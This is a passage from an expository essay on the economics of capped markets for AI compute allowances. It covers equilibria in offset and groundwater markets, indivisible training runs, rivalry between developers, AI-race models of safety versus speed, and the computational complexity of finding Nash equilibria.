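In the eight-firm experiment, the four firms with the largest projects make all the credits, and the other four only buy. About 63% of the excess emissions are offset. Welsh and colleagues note that this share is higher than with four firms, but they changed more than the number of firms. If every firm invested at every opportunity, the firms in the four-firm experiment could make 1.2 times as many credits as they need, and those in the eight-firm experiment almost 1.9 times as many. A new credit also lowers the price by only 10 cents when there are eight firms.

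### Did the networks find an equilibrium?

The direct test for a Nash equilibrium among the eight firms would hold seven firms' strategies fixed, train the eighth to do as well as it can against them, and measure how much it gains. Welsh and colleagues report no such test. They compare each firm's cost with the full penalty it would pay if it did nothing, but a strategy can easily beat doing nothing without being the best available.

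The four-firm experiment allows a rough check, because all the firms need the same number of credits and pay the same price per credit for projects. If firm Two invested at random a third of the time, it would get on average half a credit for $25 at each step, just like firm Four. If it also stopped buying, its cost should be close to firm Four's $1,932 instead of $2,132, a saving of about 9%.

The eight-firm results have the same problem. Firm Five pays more than firm Four, although it needs a third fewer credits. If it made and bought as many credits as firm Four, it could expect to pay at most about $1,694, 3% less than it pays now. These figures are estimates, because the other firms would react a little to the changed price and holdings. Still, they suggest that the networks had not reached an equilibrium, or had reached only a rough approximation of one.

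The reported savings are also too large. As in the two-firm model, making a credit costs as much as the penalty it avoids, so firms that trade only among themselves can't save money as a group. Together the four firms should pay about $10,000, but their reported costs add up to $8,179. The average imbalance between purchases and sales, 0.17 credits, is far too small to explain the difference, unless larger imbalances at particular moments cancelled out over the two years.

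Firm Four, for example, spends $1,200 on 24 credits and ends up about 25.8 credits short, which costs it another $1,291. The total is $2,491, but its reported cost is $1,932. The payoff formula used in training probably explains most of this gap, because it counts first-year credits twice, as if a firm could use them at both deadlines. If 12 of firm Four's 24 credits counted twice, its cost would be $1,900, close to the reported figure.

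Even with correct accounting, the assumed price would remain a problem. In both offset papers, a firm lowers the price when it invests but doesn't raise it when it buys, so the firms lack the kind of market power that made developer 1 buy fewer allowances in the earlier examples. The price can also fall well below $50 mid-year even when the firms are certain to be short of credits, although nobody should sell a credit for much less than $50 if every extra one is sure to save somebody that much.

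Welsh and colleagues acknowledge that their model takes the price as given, and they suggest letting the market determine it in future work. They also didn't fit the model to real data, which are scarce. By September 2025, Canada's federal system had registered 32 projects and issued 5,000 credits.

### A price set by many firms

Shrivats and colleagues let supply and demand set the price in their model of solar energy certificates, which also lets firms make certificates as well as trade them. As in the offset models, a firm trades at a rate proportional to the difference between what a certificate is worth to it and the price. As with allowances, one more certificate is worth the penalty π times the probability of a shortage, but here it is the firm's own probability of falling short, y_i, that counts. The trading rate is therefore

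v_i = (π y_i − p)/κ.

Purchases and sales have to cancel out. If all firms have the same κ, this means that

p = π × (the average of the y_i).

Suppose the penalty is 8, half the firms have a 75% chance of falling short, and the other half have a 25% chance. A certificate is then worth 6 to the first group and 2 to the second. The price is the average of these values, 4, and the first group buys at the same rate as the second sells. If trading costs differ, firms with lower costs count for more in the average.

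In February 2020 a New Jersey solar certificate cost roughly $230 and the penalty was $258. By this formula, the average chance of falling short would have been about 89%. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a single compliance period, while New Jersey's firms could bank certificates.

In this model, the price can end between zero and the penalty because trading costs stop firms from buying everything they need at the last minute. At the deadline, y_i is 1 for firms that are short and 0 for the rest, so the price depends on how many are short.

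Shrivats and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming infinitely many firms, which is called a mean-field approximation. No single firm then affects the price, and each firm only has to know its own holdings and the overall distribution of everyone else's. Each firm's best strategy depends on that distribution, and the firms' strategies together produce it. Shrivats and colleagues prove that exactly one distribution leads firms to choose strategies that reproduce it, so the model has a unique Nash equilibrium.

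With a finite number of firms, these strategies are only approximately an equilibrium. The most a firm could gain by deviating shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows, but we can't tell from the theorem how large that gain is in a market of five firms.

The clearing condition suggests why five firms may be too few for the mean-field strategy. If N firms have the same trading cost κ and one of them buys at rate v, it raises the price by κv/(N − 1). With 200 firms, this is about 0.5% of κv, which a firm can safely ignore. With five firms it is 25%, so a large developer using the mean-field strategy would ignore a substantial effect on the price it pays.

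### A price set by a few farmers

California's water districts provide an example with fewer participants. Under a 2014 law, local agencies limit how much groundwater people can pump, and many are experimenting with letting farmers trade their pumping rights. *A groundwater market model* (Cialenco and Ludkovski, 2025) considers a closed market that must clear exactly, so every unit one farmer buys must come from another. Nobody can create new rights, so the model has no equivalent of an offset project.

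The model includes an imaginary player who sets the price and whose payoff is the price multiplied by the farmers' net sales. Since purchases and sales balance, this payoff is zero at any price, so the player has no reason to change the price.

As a result, every price supports a Nash equilibrium when there is only one period and each farmer has enough water to meet their minimum needs. The two developers in our example start with 5 allowances each and value another unit at 10 − x_1 and 6 − x_2. At a price of 4, developer 1 wants to buy one allowance and developer 2 wants to sell three, so they trade one. Developer 2 would like to sell more but can't make developer 1 buy, so it can't gain by changing its strategy. At a price of 6, both want to sell and nobody trades, which is also an equilibrium.

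Of these equilibria, only the one at a price of 3 lets both developers trade exactly as much as they want. It gives them a combined gain of 4, compared with 3 at a price of 4 and nothing at a price of 6. Cialenco and Ludkovski prove that the corresponding price in their model is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would make one farmer better off without making another worse off. But other prices are also Nash equilibria, so the market needs some other way to reach this one, such as an exchange that searches for the price at which orders balance.

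Banking makes the farmers' choices more strategic because water that one farmer saves will lower next year's price, which helps farmers who will be buying and hurts those who will be selling. In an example with two farmers, Cialenco and Ludkovski assume that the clearing price will always apply in the second year, then calculate how much each farmer should save in the first year for every amount the other might save. The resulting two curves cross once, at savings of about 3.4 and 2.1 units out of a total of 90.

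Banking raises the first year's price from 0.97 to 1.00 and lowers the second year's price in a drought from 1.29 to 1.23. Both farmers are better off, but by only 0.1–0.2%. The general theory guarantees a mixed-strategy equilibrium here. Cialenco and Ludkovski expect the curves to cross only once, but they don't prove it.

The regulator's announcements about the second year also affect the first. If it committed to stopping all trade during a drought, farmers would have to save more water for themselves. A compute regulator could likewise change how many allowances developers bank this year by announcing what it will do if they run short next year.

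The two-farmer example already requires one optimisation inside another, because each amount of savings leads to a different clearing price in every kind of weather. With more farmers or more years, the number of combinations grows very quickly, as it does with the offset grid. In a sequel, *Multiperiod Groundwater Markets*, Cialenco and Ludkovski (2026) let the market determine prices over several years and use machine learning for the calculations. They improve one participant's strategy at a time while holding the others fixed, a method called best-response iteration.

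Best-response iteration, unlike Nash-DQN, includes a test for equilibrium. If the process stops because nobody can improve, the strategies are an equilibrium to within the accuracy of the calculations. But it may never stop, as in the earlier example with no pure equilibrium, where the seller and the large buyer would keep changing their quantities in response to each other.

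## Do indivisible training runs and races between developers break the equilibrium?

The existence proof for price-takers assumed that an extra unit of compute is never worth more than the one before, and that developers don't care how much their rivals use. If a training run is worthless until it is complete, the market may have no clearing price, as with the fixed-size offset projects. Rivalry usually doesn't rule out an equilibrium unless the winner takes everything, but it changes what an allowance is worth and can give developers a reason to buy allowances they don't need.

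### One and a half training runs

Suppose two developers each need 2 units of compute for a training run worth 10, and the cap is 3. Fewer than 2 units are useless and more than 2 add nothing. The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrative. If an allowance for one unit costs less than 5, both developers want 2, so total demand is 4. If it costs more than 5, neither wants any. At exactly 5, each is indifferent between buying 2 and buying none, so total demand can be 0, 2 or 4. It can never be 3, so no price clears the market.

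The earlier proof fails at the step that needs a straight line to touch V(Q), the most that Q units can be worth, without going below it anywhere. Here V(2) and V(3) are both 10 and V(4) is 20, because a third unit is no use without a fourth. Any line on or above all these points is at least 15 when Q is 3, which is 5 more than V(3).

The market would clear at a price of 5 under a cap of 2, with one run going ahead, and at any price from 0 to 5 under a cap of 4. A regulator could therefore avoid the problem by choosing a cap that fits a whole number of runs. But it would have to know how much compute each run needs, and real runs differ in size.

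Banking can also help. If the cap is 3 in each of two years and both developers have a run worth 10 each year, the six allowances are enough for three runs. With no interest, a price of 5 clears the market in both years. One run goes ahead in the first year, someone saves the spare allowance, and two runs go ahead in the second. But developers then use 4 units in the second year, one more than that year's cap.

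### How large the mismatch can be

In 1969 the economist Ross Starr showed that the mismatch between supply and demand in markets like this has a limit that doesn't grow with the number of traders. With one kind of allowance, the mismatch can be kept to half a training run. At the price where total demand jumps past the cap, some developers are indifferent between a smaller and a larger amount. If they all start at the smaller amount and switch one at a time to the larger amount, total demand rises from below the cap to above it in steps no larger than one run, so at some point it is within half a run of the cap.

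Starr's *Shapley–Folkman theorem* gives L√n as the general bound on the mismatch, where n is the number of goods or the number of traders, whichever is smaller, and L measures the largest gap in any trader's options. For a choice between 0 and 2 units of a single good, L is 1 and so is the bound, which equals the mismatch in the example. If developers can't exceed the cap, they may have to settle for the nearest possible total below it, which can leave almost a whole run's worth of allowances unused.

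One spare unit is about 1% of the cap when a hundred developers share 101 units, but a third of the cap when two developers share 3. Frontier AI is closer to the smaller market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI accounts for 28% of the compute that five leading developers use. If OpenAI put half of its compute into one run, and the cap covered only those five companies, the run would use 14% of the cap. Starr's bound would still hold, but it would allow a lot of waste.

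Divisible uses of compute can help the market clear by taking up units that the training runs leave unused. Suppose the two runs are worth 12 and 8, and a third developer uses compute only to answer customers' queries and values another unit at 6 − x_3. Under the cap of 3, a price of 5 now clears the market. The run worth 12 goes ahead because it is worth 6 per unit, the run worth 8 doesn't because it is worth 4 per unit, and the third developer uses the remaining unit. The market would also clear under any other cap from 2 to 4. It still would not clear under a cap of 5, because at a price of 4 the developers want either 4 units or 6 in total.

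Hübner (2025), in *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?*, uses a similar example. Customers need 5 units of electricity. Some suppliers are divisible, meaning they can sell any amount up to 2, and others can sell only 0 or 2. The two cheapest suppliers sell 2 each, so the third cheapest has to sell 1. A clearing price exists only if that third supplier is divisible. If costs are random, the chance of this equals the share of divisible suppliers.

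Real auctions show the same pattern. Hübner examined electricity auctions in nine European countries on 281 days in 2023. A clearing price existed on more than 80% of days in Austria, Switzerland and Poland, but on fewer than 20% in France, Germany and Great Britain. Clearing prices tended to exist more often where divisible bids made up more of the volume. This suggests that a quota market would clear more easily under a cap on all AI compute than under Christoph's cap on high-stakes training runs, because the compute used to serve customers is divisible.

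### How electricity markets price indivisible plants

Many power plants cost money to start and can't run below a minimum output. Stevens, Cramton and Toniotti (2026), in *Does Financial Trading Smooth Non-Convex Markets?*, describe a plant that can sell either 100 megawatt-hours or nothing and needs $30 per megawatt-hour. One customer will buy 90 at that price, and another would buy the last 10 but will pay at most $20 each. Running the plant is worthwhile, but no single price works for both the plant and the second customer, because the plant loses money below $30 and the customer loses money above $20.

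American market operators handle this with side payments. They decide which plants should run, set a price, and then compensate plants that would lose money at that price. In the example, the operator could set the price at $20 and pay the plant an extra $1,000. In PJM, the largest US electricity market, these payments came to about $7.9 million a month.

Stevens and colleagues note that side payments can encourage companies to game the rules. *A Convex Primal Formulation for Convex Hull Pricing* (2016) points out that the payments also differ from plant to plant, so a company considering a new plant can't easily tell whether it would be profitable. Convex hull pricing, which the Midwestern operator MISO uses in an approximate form, chooses the price that minimizes certain side payments.

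For the two developers with a cap of 3, that price is 5. One run goes ahead, and whoever holds the spare allowance misses out on the 5 it should have sold for. At a price of 4, the holder would miss out on 4, but the second developer would also miss a run that would have earned it 2, for a total of 6. At a price of 6, the total would be 8. The smallest total, 5, equals the gap between the straight line and V(3).

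Unlike an electricity operator, which must match supply and demand at every moment, a compute regulator can simply buy back the spare allowance for 5 and leave it unused. This reduces the cap to 2, at which the market clears. But the regulator would need to know that the allowance really was spare, and a developer could exaggerate how much compute its run needs in order to be paid for the rest. Choosing which runs should go ahead also becomes difficult when there are many.

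Stevens and colleagues also find that financial traders help. These traders buy and sell divisible amounts at prices close to the market price. After PJM began to charge them a fee in 2020, they traded much less, and side payments in the real-time market rose by 80%.

### A Nash equilibrium without a clearing price

The two developers can still have a Nash equilibrium, because it doesn't require a price that suits everyone. Suppose each starts with 1.5 allowances and chooses whether to buy or sell half an allowance for 5 on an exchange. If one buys and the other sells, the buyer completes a run worth 10 and pays 5, so each ends up with 5. If both choose the same side, neither can complete a run and both get nothing. When one is buying and the other is selling, then, neither gains by switching sides.

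There are two pure equilibria, one with each developer as the buyer. There is also a mixed one, in which each chooses to buy half the time. Each then gets 2.5 on average, and half the time no run takes place.

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any game like this with finitely many options, because developers can use mixed strategies, which choose among the options at random. A developer can buy with any probability from 0 to 1, and its expected payoff is linear in that probability, so the theorem by Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan applies to the probabilities.

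Randomising doesn't help price-takers in the same way. At a price of 5, each developer could run with probability 3/4, and their average demand would be exactly 3. But their actual demand would be 4 units with probability 9/16, 2 units with probability 6/16, and nothing with probability 1/16. A cap that holds only on average isn't much use if a regulator wants to prevent developers from using large amounts of compute at any one time.

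### Smooth performance, uneven revenue

All of this assumes that three quarters of a run is worthless, and the evidence on performance suggests otherwise. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite several experiments in which the performance of neural networks followed a power law,

performance = B X^β,

where X is compute and B and β are constants. If β is one half, four times as much compute gives twice the performance, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on whether safety work scales the same way.

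The assumption that a developer needs two units to train anything useful is an extreme case. With 1.5 units, it could probably train a somewhat weaker model, or save its progress and finish the run later. The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time, so a run that doesn't fit under this year's cap may fit under next year's.

But developers earn money from customers. If most customers switch to whichever model is best, a small improvement could earn a developer a lot if it overtakes its rival and very little if it stays behind. Revenue would then jump at the point of overtaking, even though performance rises smoothly, and that point would depend on how much compute the rival used.

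### When rivals' compute matters

Suppose two developers compete for customers worth 100 in total. Each gets a share of the revenue equal to its share of the compute, and each unit costs 1 to run. Developer i's payoff is

100 x_i/(x_1 + x_2) − x_i.

If its rival uses x_j units, a developer's net gain from one more unit is 100 x_j/(x_1 + x_2)² − 1. Without a cap, this gain reaches zero when each developer uses 25 units. Each then earns 50, spends 25 and nets 25.

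Now suppose a regulator caps the total at 30 and gives each developer 15 free allowances. Each still earns 50 but spends only 15, so it nets 35. The cap makes both developers better off because it limits their spending on a contest that neither was winning. In the earlier examples, a binding cap always cost the industry money.

If each developer treats both the price and its rival's compute as fixed, another unit of compute is worth 100 × 15/30² − 1, or about 0.67. At that allowance price neither wants to trade, so the market clears. If the regulator auctioned the allowances at 0.67 instead, each developer would pay 10 and net 25, the same as without a cap. Each would net 25 under any cap below 50 in this contest, because the auction raises as much as the developers save on compute.

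Rivalry does not in itself remove the equilibrium. The market can be modelled as a game in which an exchange chooses a price p between zero and some high limit to maximise p(Σx_i − Q), while each developer chooses its own compute. If every developer's payoff is continuous and is concave in its own compute, the Debreu–Glicksberg–Fan theorem guarantees an equilibrium. The market clears in this equilibrium. Demand can't exceed the cap, because the exchange would then raise the price to the limit, where developers want very little compute. If demand is below the cap, the exchange sets the price to zero. The contest meets the theorem's conditions if each developer must use at least one unit, because its payoffs are discontinuous only when both use nothing.

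However, the equilibrium no longer maximizes the developers' combined payoff. That payoff is 100 minus the compute they use, so both would do better with a much lower cap, though their customers might not.

### Buying allowances to keep them from a rival

With only two developers, it makes little sense for developer 1 to treat its rival's compute as fixed, because if the cap binds, every allowance it buys is one that developer 2 can no longer use. Total compute stays at 30, so another unit raises developer 1's share by one thirtieth. This adds 3.33 in revenue, or 2.33 after the cost of running the unit.

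At a price of 0.67, both developers now want to buy allowances and neither wants to sell. If both use all the allowances they hold, the only price that satisfies both is 2.33. At that price, each nets 35 however they divide the allowances, so the theory can't predict who gets the compute.

The difference between 0.67 and 2.33 is the value of denying a unit to the rival. The same formulas work for any number of equal developers that share a cap of 30:

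| Number of developers | Value of using one more unit | Value of denying it to rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.33 | 2.33 |

With five developers, if a buyer leaves an allowance unused to deny it to a rival, the four developers other than the rival, including the buyer, share the revenue the rival loses, so denial is worth much less to each of them.

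With two developers, the one that buys allowances may leave some unused. If developer 1 holds 25 allowances and developer 2 holds 5, developer 1 does best by using only about 17.4 units, which nets it about 60.3, compared with 58.3 if it used all 25. In this example, it starts to leave allowances unused once it holds more than 21. If it bought all of its rival's allowances, it could win all the customers with hardly any compute and net almost 100 before paying for the allowances. It would gain about 65 and its rival would lose 35, so both would benefit from a buyout at any price between those amounts.

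Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, examined how a dominant firm could use pollution rights against rivals in its own industry. The motive to harm rivals works against ordinary market power, which leads a large buyer to keep the price low by buying too few allowances. These effects could partly cancel out, but a regulator couldn't count on it.

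Exclusion is harder in a carbon market that covers many industries, because a cement works trying to buy up allowances to hurt another cement works would have to outbid power stations and refineries too. A cap on all AI compute would also bring in many other bidders, since the five leading developers probably use less than half of the total, but a cap on frontier developers alone would bring in none. A regulator could also limit how many allowances a company may hold, or cancel those it doesn't use, although either rule would restrict banking.

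### When the winner takes everything

Suppose instead that the developer with more compute wins all 100, and the two split it evenly if they tie. Both still pay for the compute they use, so this is an all-pay auction.

Without a cap, the race has no pure equilibrium. If the two developers use different amounts, the loser would do better to use nothing, and the winner would do better to use only slightly more than the loser. If they tie below 100, each would do better to use slightly more. If they tie at 100 or above, each would do better to drop out. In equilibrium, each chooses an amount at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. A developer that uses x units then wins with probability x/100, so it spends x and earns x on average. Each developer uses 50 units on average, twice as much as when they share the revenue, and makes no profit on average.

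If a regulator gives each developer a fixed quota of 15 units and forbids trade, there is a pure equilibrium after all, in which both use their full quota, tie, and net 35. Neither can use more, and a developer that used less would lose the race.

Trade makes that outcome unstable again. If developer 1 bought even a tiny fraction of an allowance, it could always use more compute than developer 2. In the resulting mixed equilibrium, developer 1 nets about 85 on average and developer 2 nets zero. Developer 1 would therefore pay up to 50 for the fraction, and developer 2 would accept anything above 35. Half that fraction would be worth just as much, so no price per allowance can describe the deal. At any ordinary price, a developer that took its rival's 15 units as fixed would want slightly more than 15 itself.

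Glicksberg's theorem doesn't cover this contest because the payoffs jump at a tie. In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proved that games of this kind have a mixed equilibrium if, roughly, payoffs jump only where players' choices match in some way, the sum of the payoffs never suddenly drops, and a player at a jump can do at least as well by moving slightly to one side. In the all-pay auction without a cap, the payoffs add up to 100 − x_1 − x_2, which has no jumps, and a developer in a tie can win by using slightly more.

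A 1999 theorem by Philip Reny guarantees a pure equilibrium in some games whose payoffs jump, but it requires the payoffs to be quasi-concave. Payoffs in the all-pay auction are not quasi-concave, because a developer's payoff falls as it spends more, jumps up when it overtakes its rival, and then falls again.

### What AI-race models find

Real competition between developers probably lies somewhere between these two contests. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the whole range. Developer n finishes at time T_n, measured in months, and its chance of winning a commercial prize is proportional to e^(−κT_n). If κ is zero, the prize is a lottery. If κ is very large, the first to finish almost always wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely to win. Gan chose this value so that three racing developers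 would each put half their compute into research, as the scenario assumes, and did not estimate it from market data.

All the developers also share the risk of a catastrophe, which slower progress reduces. In equilibrium, each developer slows down until one more month of delay would reduce the total risk by only

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, r is each developer's monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three developers, r at 0.25% and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff, the figure would be r, or 0.25%, because no developer could get ahead by moving faster.

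In Gan's main scenario, the common rule lengthens the race from 18 months to 69 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. The scenario's inputs are judgments, many of them from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the result is more informative than the exact numbers. The common rule resembles equal quotas on research compute, but Gan doesn't model trading between developers. A developer that sold part of its quota to a rival would reduce its own chance of winning the prize.

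A race can have more than one equilibrium. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profit from continuing, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If each can immediately see the other stop, every equilibrium keeps the technology below a certain level, provided the incentive to continue eventually falls below the risk. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A cap could help them coordinate, but only if each could tell that the other was complying.

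*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a numerical example. If both players are always safe, each gets a payoff of 59. Let p be the risk of disaster for a player that is always unsafe. If only one player is unsafe, it gets 121.6(1 − p) on average and the safe player gets 5.4. If both are unsafe, each gets 68(1 − p). The only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe when p is below about 0.515, and for both to be safe when p is above about 0.921. Between those values, both outcomes are equilibria.

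*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, or AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An article from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds conditions under which developers deploy a dangerous technology despite a negative expected value.

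Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With only a few firms, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can afford to spend more on safety. A tight compute cap on a handful of developers could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. In an interview for the university's article, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. Developers in the contest with a cap of 30 have a similar incentive, since the cap raises each developer's payoff from 25 to 35.

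Jensen and colleagues' model is closer to a compute market, because developers buy compute at a set price and split it between performance and safety. They find the pure equilibria numerically and report that mixed or multiple equilibria are rare unless payoffs change abruptly, for example when a developer might prefer to drop out.

An allowance price would raise the cost of compute in their model. When developers are identical, this makes a disaster less likely if and only if

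θ > α/β.

α and β measure how strongly extra compute improves safety and performance, respectively, and θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises. Suppose α and β are both one half, and a cap leads every developer to use a quarter as much compute on safety and a quarter as much on performance. If θ is 2, each developer's odds of avoiding a disaster double. If θ is one half, the odds fall by about 29%, because the developers lose more from less safety work than they gain from weaker models.

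## How hard is the equilibrium to compute?

A laptop can find the equilibrium price in a fraction of a second if the market trades one type of divisible allowance, but no known method is guaranteed to finish within a lifetime for some other market designs.

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a procedure that always finds an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in a finite number of steps. Researchers began studying how long computing an equilibrium takes only much later. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so a computer can't write them as fractions. Nash described a three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has such probabilities. Computer scientists therefore usually look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching. Goldberg warns that in some three-player games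 an approximate equilibrium can be far from any exact one, even when ε is tiny.

A procedure that eventually finishes may still take too long to be useful. Computer scientists call a method fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input. If the number of steps grows with the cube of the length, doubling the input multiplies the steps by eight, whereas with exponential growth a few extra bits of input can double them. Lemke and Howson's procedure takes exponentially many steps on some games.

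### A line that must end somewhere

In the 1990s the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD with a puzzle called End of the Line. Suppose every place on a map has a label of n bits, and two short programs describe the roads. Given a place, the first program outputs the next place and the second outputs the previous one. A road runs from x to y only if the first program outputs y when given x and the second outputs x when given y, so roads never fork or merge. The place labelled with all zeros has a road out but no road in. The task is to find any other place that has a road in or a road out, but not both.

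With n = 3, the line might run 000 → 101 → 011 → 110 and then stop, so 110 is an answer. As in the maze described earlier, an answer always exists, because a line that can't fork or merge has to stop somewhere. But with n = 100, the line could pass through about 10^30 places. A computer taking a billion steps a second could need 40 trillion years to reach the end, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every pair of programs.

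PPAD contains every search problem that a computer can quickly translate into End of the Line. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a computer can also quickly translate End of the Line into it, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD.

Colouring the possible prices shows how finding a market equilibrium relates to the End of the Line puzzle. With one kind of allowance, a price is red if developers want more than the cap and black if they want less. The lowest price is red and the highest is black, so somewhere a red price is next to a black one, and bisection finds the spot. With two prices to set, the candidates fill a square grid and need three colours. Goldberg explains that if the colours along the edges follow certain rules, all three must meet somewhere inside. Bisection no longer works, because cutting the grid in half doesn't show which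 half to keep. Following the border between two of the colours in from the edge until it reaches the third does work, but this is an End of the Line puzzle, and the border may wind through almost the whole grid first.

In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete with four players, and a proof for three soon followed. Researchers still had some hope that the two-player problem would be easier, partly because two-player equilibria never require irrational numbers when the payoffs are rational. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that it is PPAD-complete too.

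### Why "NP-complete" is the wrong label

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A typical NP-complete problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The corresponding problem for Nash equilibria is to decide whether a finite game has one, and the answer is always yes.

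Finding a Nash equilibrium is very unlikely to be as hard as an NP-complete problem, by an argument Nimrod Megiddo gave in 1988. Suppose someone could turn any formula into a game so that, from any equilibrium of the game, you could tell whether the formula can be true. For a formula that can't be true, the equilibrium would then be a short proof that no setting of the variables works. Most experts think that some of these formulas have no short proof, so such a conversion is very unlikely to exist.

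Welsh and colleagues, who trained neural networks to find equilibria in offset markets, misstate how hard the problem is. They write that finding Nash equilibria with finitely many players is "in general, an NP-complete problem", and their abstract calls it NP-hard, but they cite Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, who proved that it is PPAD-complete. Welsh and colleagues also write that nobody can solve the problem efficiently unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast method. Nobody has proved this claim either. If P = NP, then equilibria are easy to find, but they could be easy to find even if P and NP differ.

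The mistake doesn't undermine their decision to approximate, since no fast general method is known either way. But the citation doesn't show that the equilibrium of their own market is hard to compute. In the earlier two-firm version, each step was a game with two choices per firm, small enough to solve by hand, and the difficulty came from the number of these games.

Some related problems are NP-hard. Goldberg gives the example of finding an equilibrium that guarantees the players a certain payoff. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the players at least a certain total payoff, or whether a game has more than one equilibrium. Megiddo's argument doesn't apply to these questions because the answer to each can be no. A regulator would often care more about them than about finding any one equilibrium. For example, it might want to know whether a quota market has a second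 equilibrium with a much higher price.

### Which quota markets are easy

The difficulty of finding an equilibrium varies greatly between designs, even if the person doing the calculation knows every developer's payoffs:

| Design | Difficulty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One divisible allowance, price-takers | Fast | Demand never rises with the price, so bisection works |
| A few large developers, straight-line demand | Fast | The equilibrium solves linear equations |
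| Monotone game with a shared cap | Fast | Small steps bring everyone closer to the equilibrium |
| General concave game | PPAD-complete | It can contain any finite game |
| Many goods, traders with limited budgets | PPAD-complete | Prices change what traders can afford |
| Indivisible training runs | NP-hard in general | Someone has to find runs that fit the cap |
| Game over many periods | At least as hard as PPAD in general | A game with one period is an ordinary game |

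In the earlier example with two strategic developers, the equations were 3x_1 + x_2 = 24 and x_1 + 3x_2 = 22. The standard method for n such equations takes about n³/3 multiplications, or about 330 million for a thousand developers, which a laptop can do in about a second. Extra limits, such as a maximum for each developer, don't make this much harder. The two developers act as if they were jointly maximising

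24x_1 + 22x_2 − (3/2)x_1² − (3/2)x_2² − x_1x_2,

and computers can quickly maximise a concave function like this one within linear limits.

Other games have no single function to maximise but are still easy because they are monotone. Let g_i(x) be what one more unit is worth to developer i when x lists everybody's choices. A game is monotone if, for any two lists of choices x and y,

Σ (g_i(x) − g_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≤ 0.

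Roughly, this means that extra compute becomes less attractive overall as developers use more of it. Rosen's condition for a unique normalised equilibrium is a strict version of this inequality, with a weight for each developer.

A computer can use this property to find the equilibrium for the three price-taking developers with a cap of 15. It starts them at 5 units each. In every round, it raises each developer's use by half of what another unit is worth to that developer, then subtracts the same amount from all three to bring the total back to 15. The developers move to 6, 5 and 4 units, then to 6.5, 5 and 3.5, then to 6.75, 5 and 3.25. The distance to the equilibrium of 7, 5 and 3 units halves every round. A similar method works in any game where the inequality holds by a sufficient margin and the g_i don't change too abruptly.

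Rivalry doesn't necessarily make the equilibrium harder to compute. For example, the contest in which two developers split revenue of 100 in proportion to their compute is monotone. More compute at developer 2 changes the value of another unit to developer 1, and more compute at developer 1 has an equal and opposite effect on developer 2, so the two effects cancel in the sum that defines monotonicity.

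If a game isn't monotone, concave payoffs still guarantee an equilibrium but not a fast way to find it. Any finite game becomes a concave game when the players choose probabilities, so concave games are at least as hard to solve as finite ones. Papadimitriou, Emmanouil-Vasileios Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Manolis Zampetakis showed that finding an approximate equilibrium of a general concave game is in PPAD, so the problem is PPAD-complete.

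### Many kinds of allowance

A regulator might issue separate allowances for different years, regions or risks. *Settling the Complexity of Arrow-Debreu Equilibria in Markets with Additively Separable Utilities* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2009) studies markets where traders pay for the goods they want by selling the goods they have. If every unit of a good is worth the same to a trader, a computer can find equilibrium prices quickly. If the value of a unit can drop just once, say after the first ten units, the problem is PPAD-complete.

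Their proof turns a two-player game into a market. They first build a market whose prices must all be between 1 and 2, so that each price minus 1 can represent a probability, up to a scaling factor. They then add small traders, chosen so that the market clears only when these probabilities form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. If each player has n options, the market needs 2n + 2 goods.

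The proof applies only to markets with a very large number of goods, because a fast algorithm already existed for traders with this kind of preference when the number of goods is fixed. It also relies on prices affecting what traders can afford. If developers can always pay for the allowances they want, the earlier argument for price-takers still works with many kinds of allowance. The equilibrium maximises the total value of compute under all the caps, which is another concave problem. Montgomery's pollution licences for many places are easy to price for the same reason. But the argument fails if some start-ups can't afford the allowances they need.

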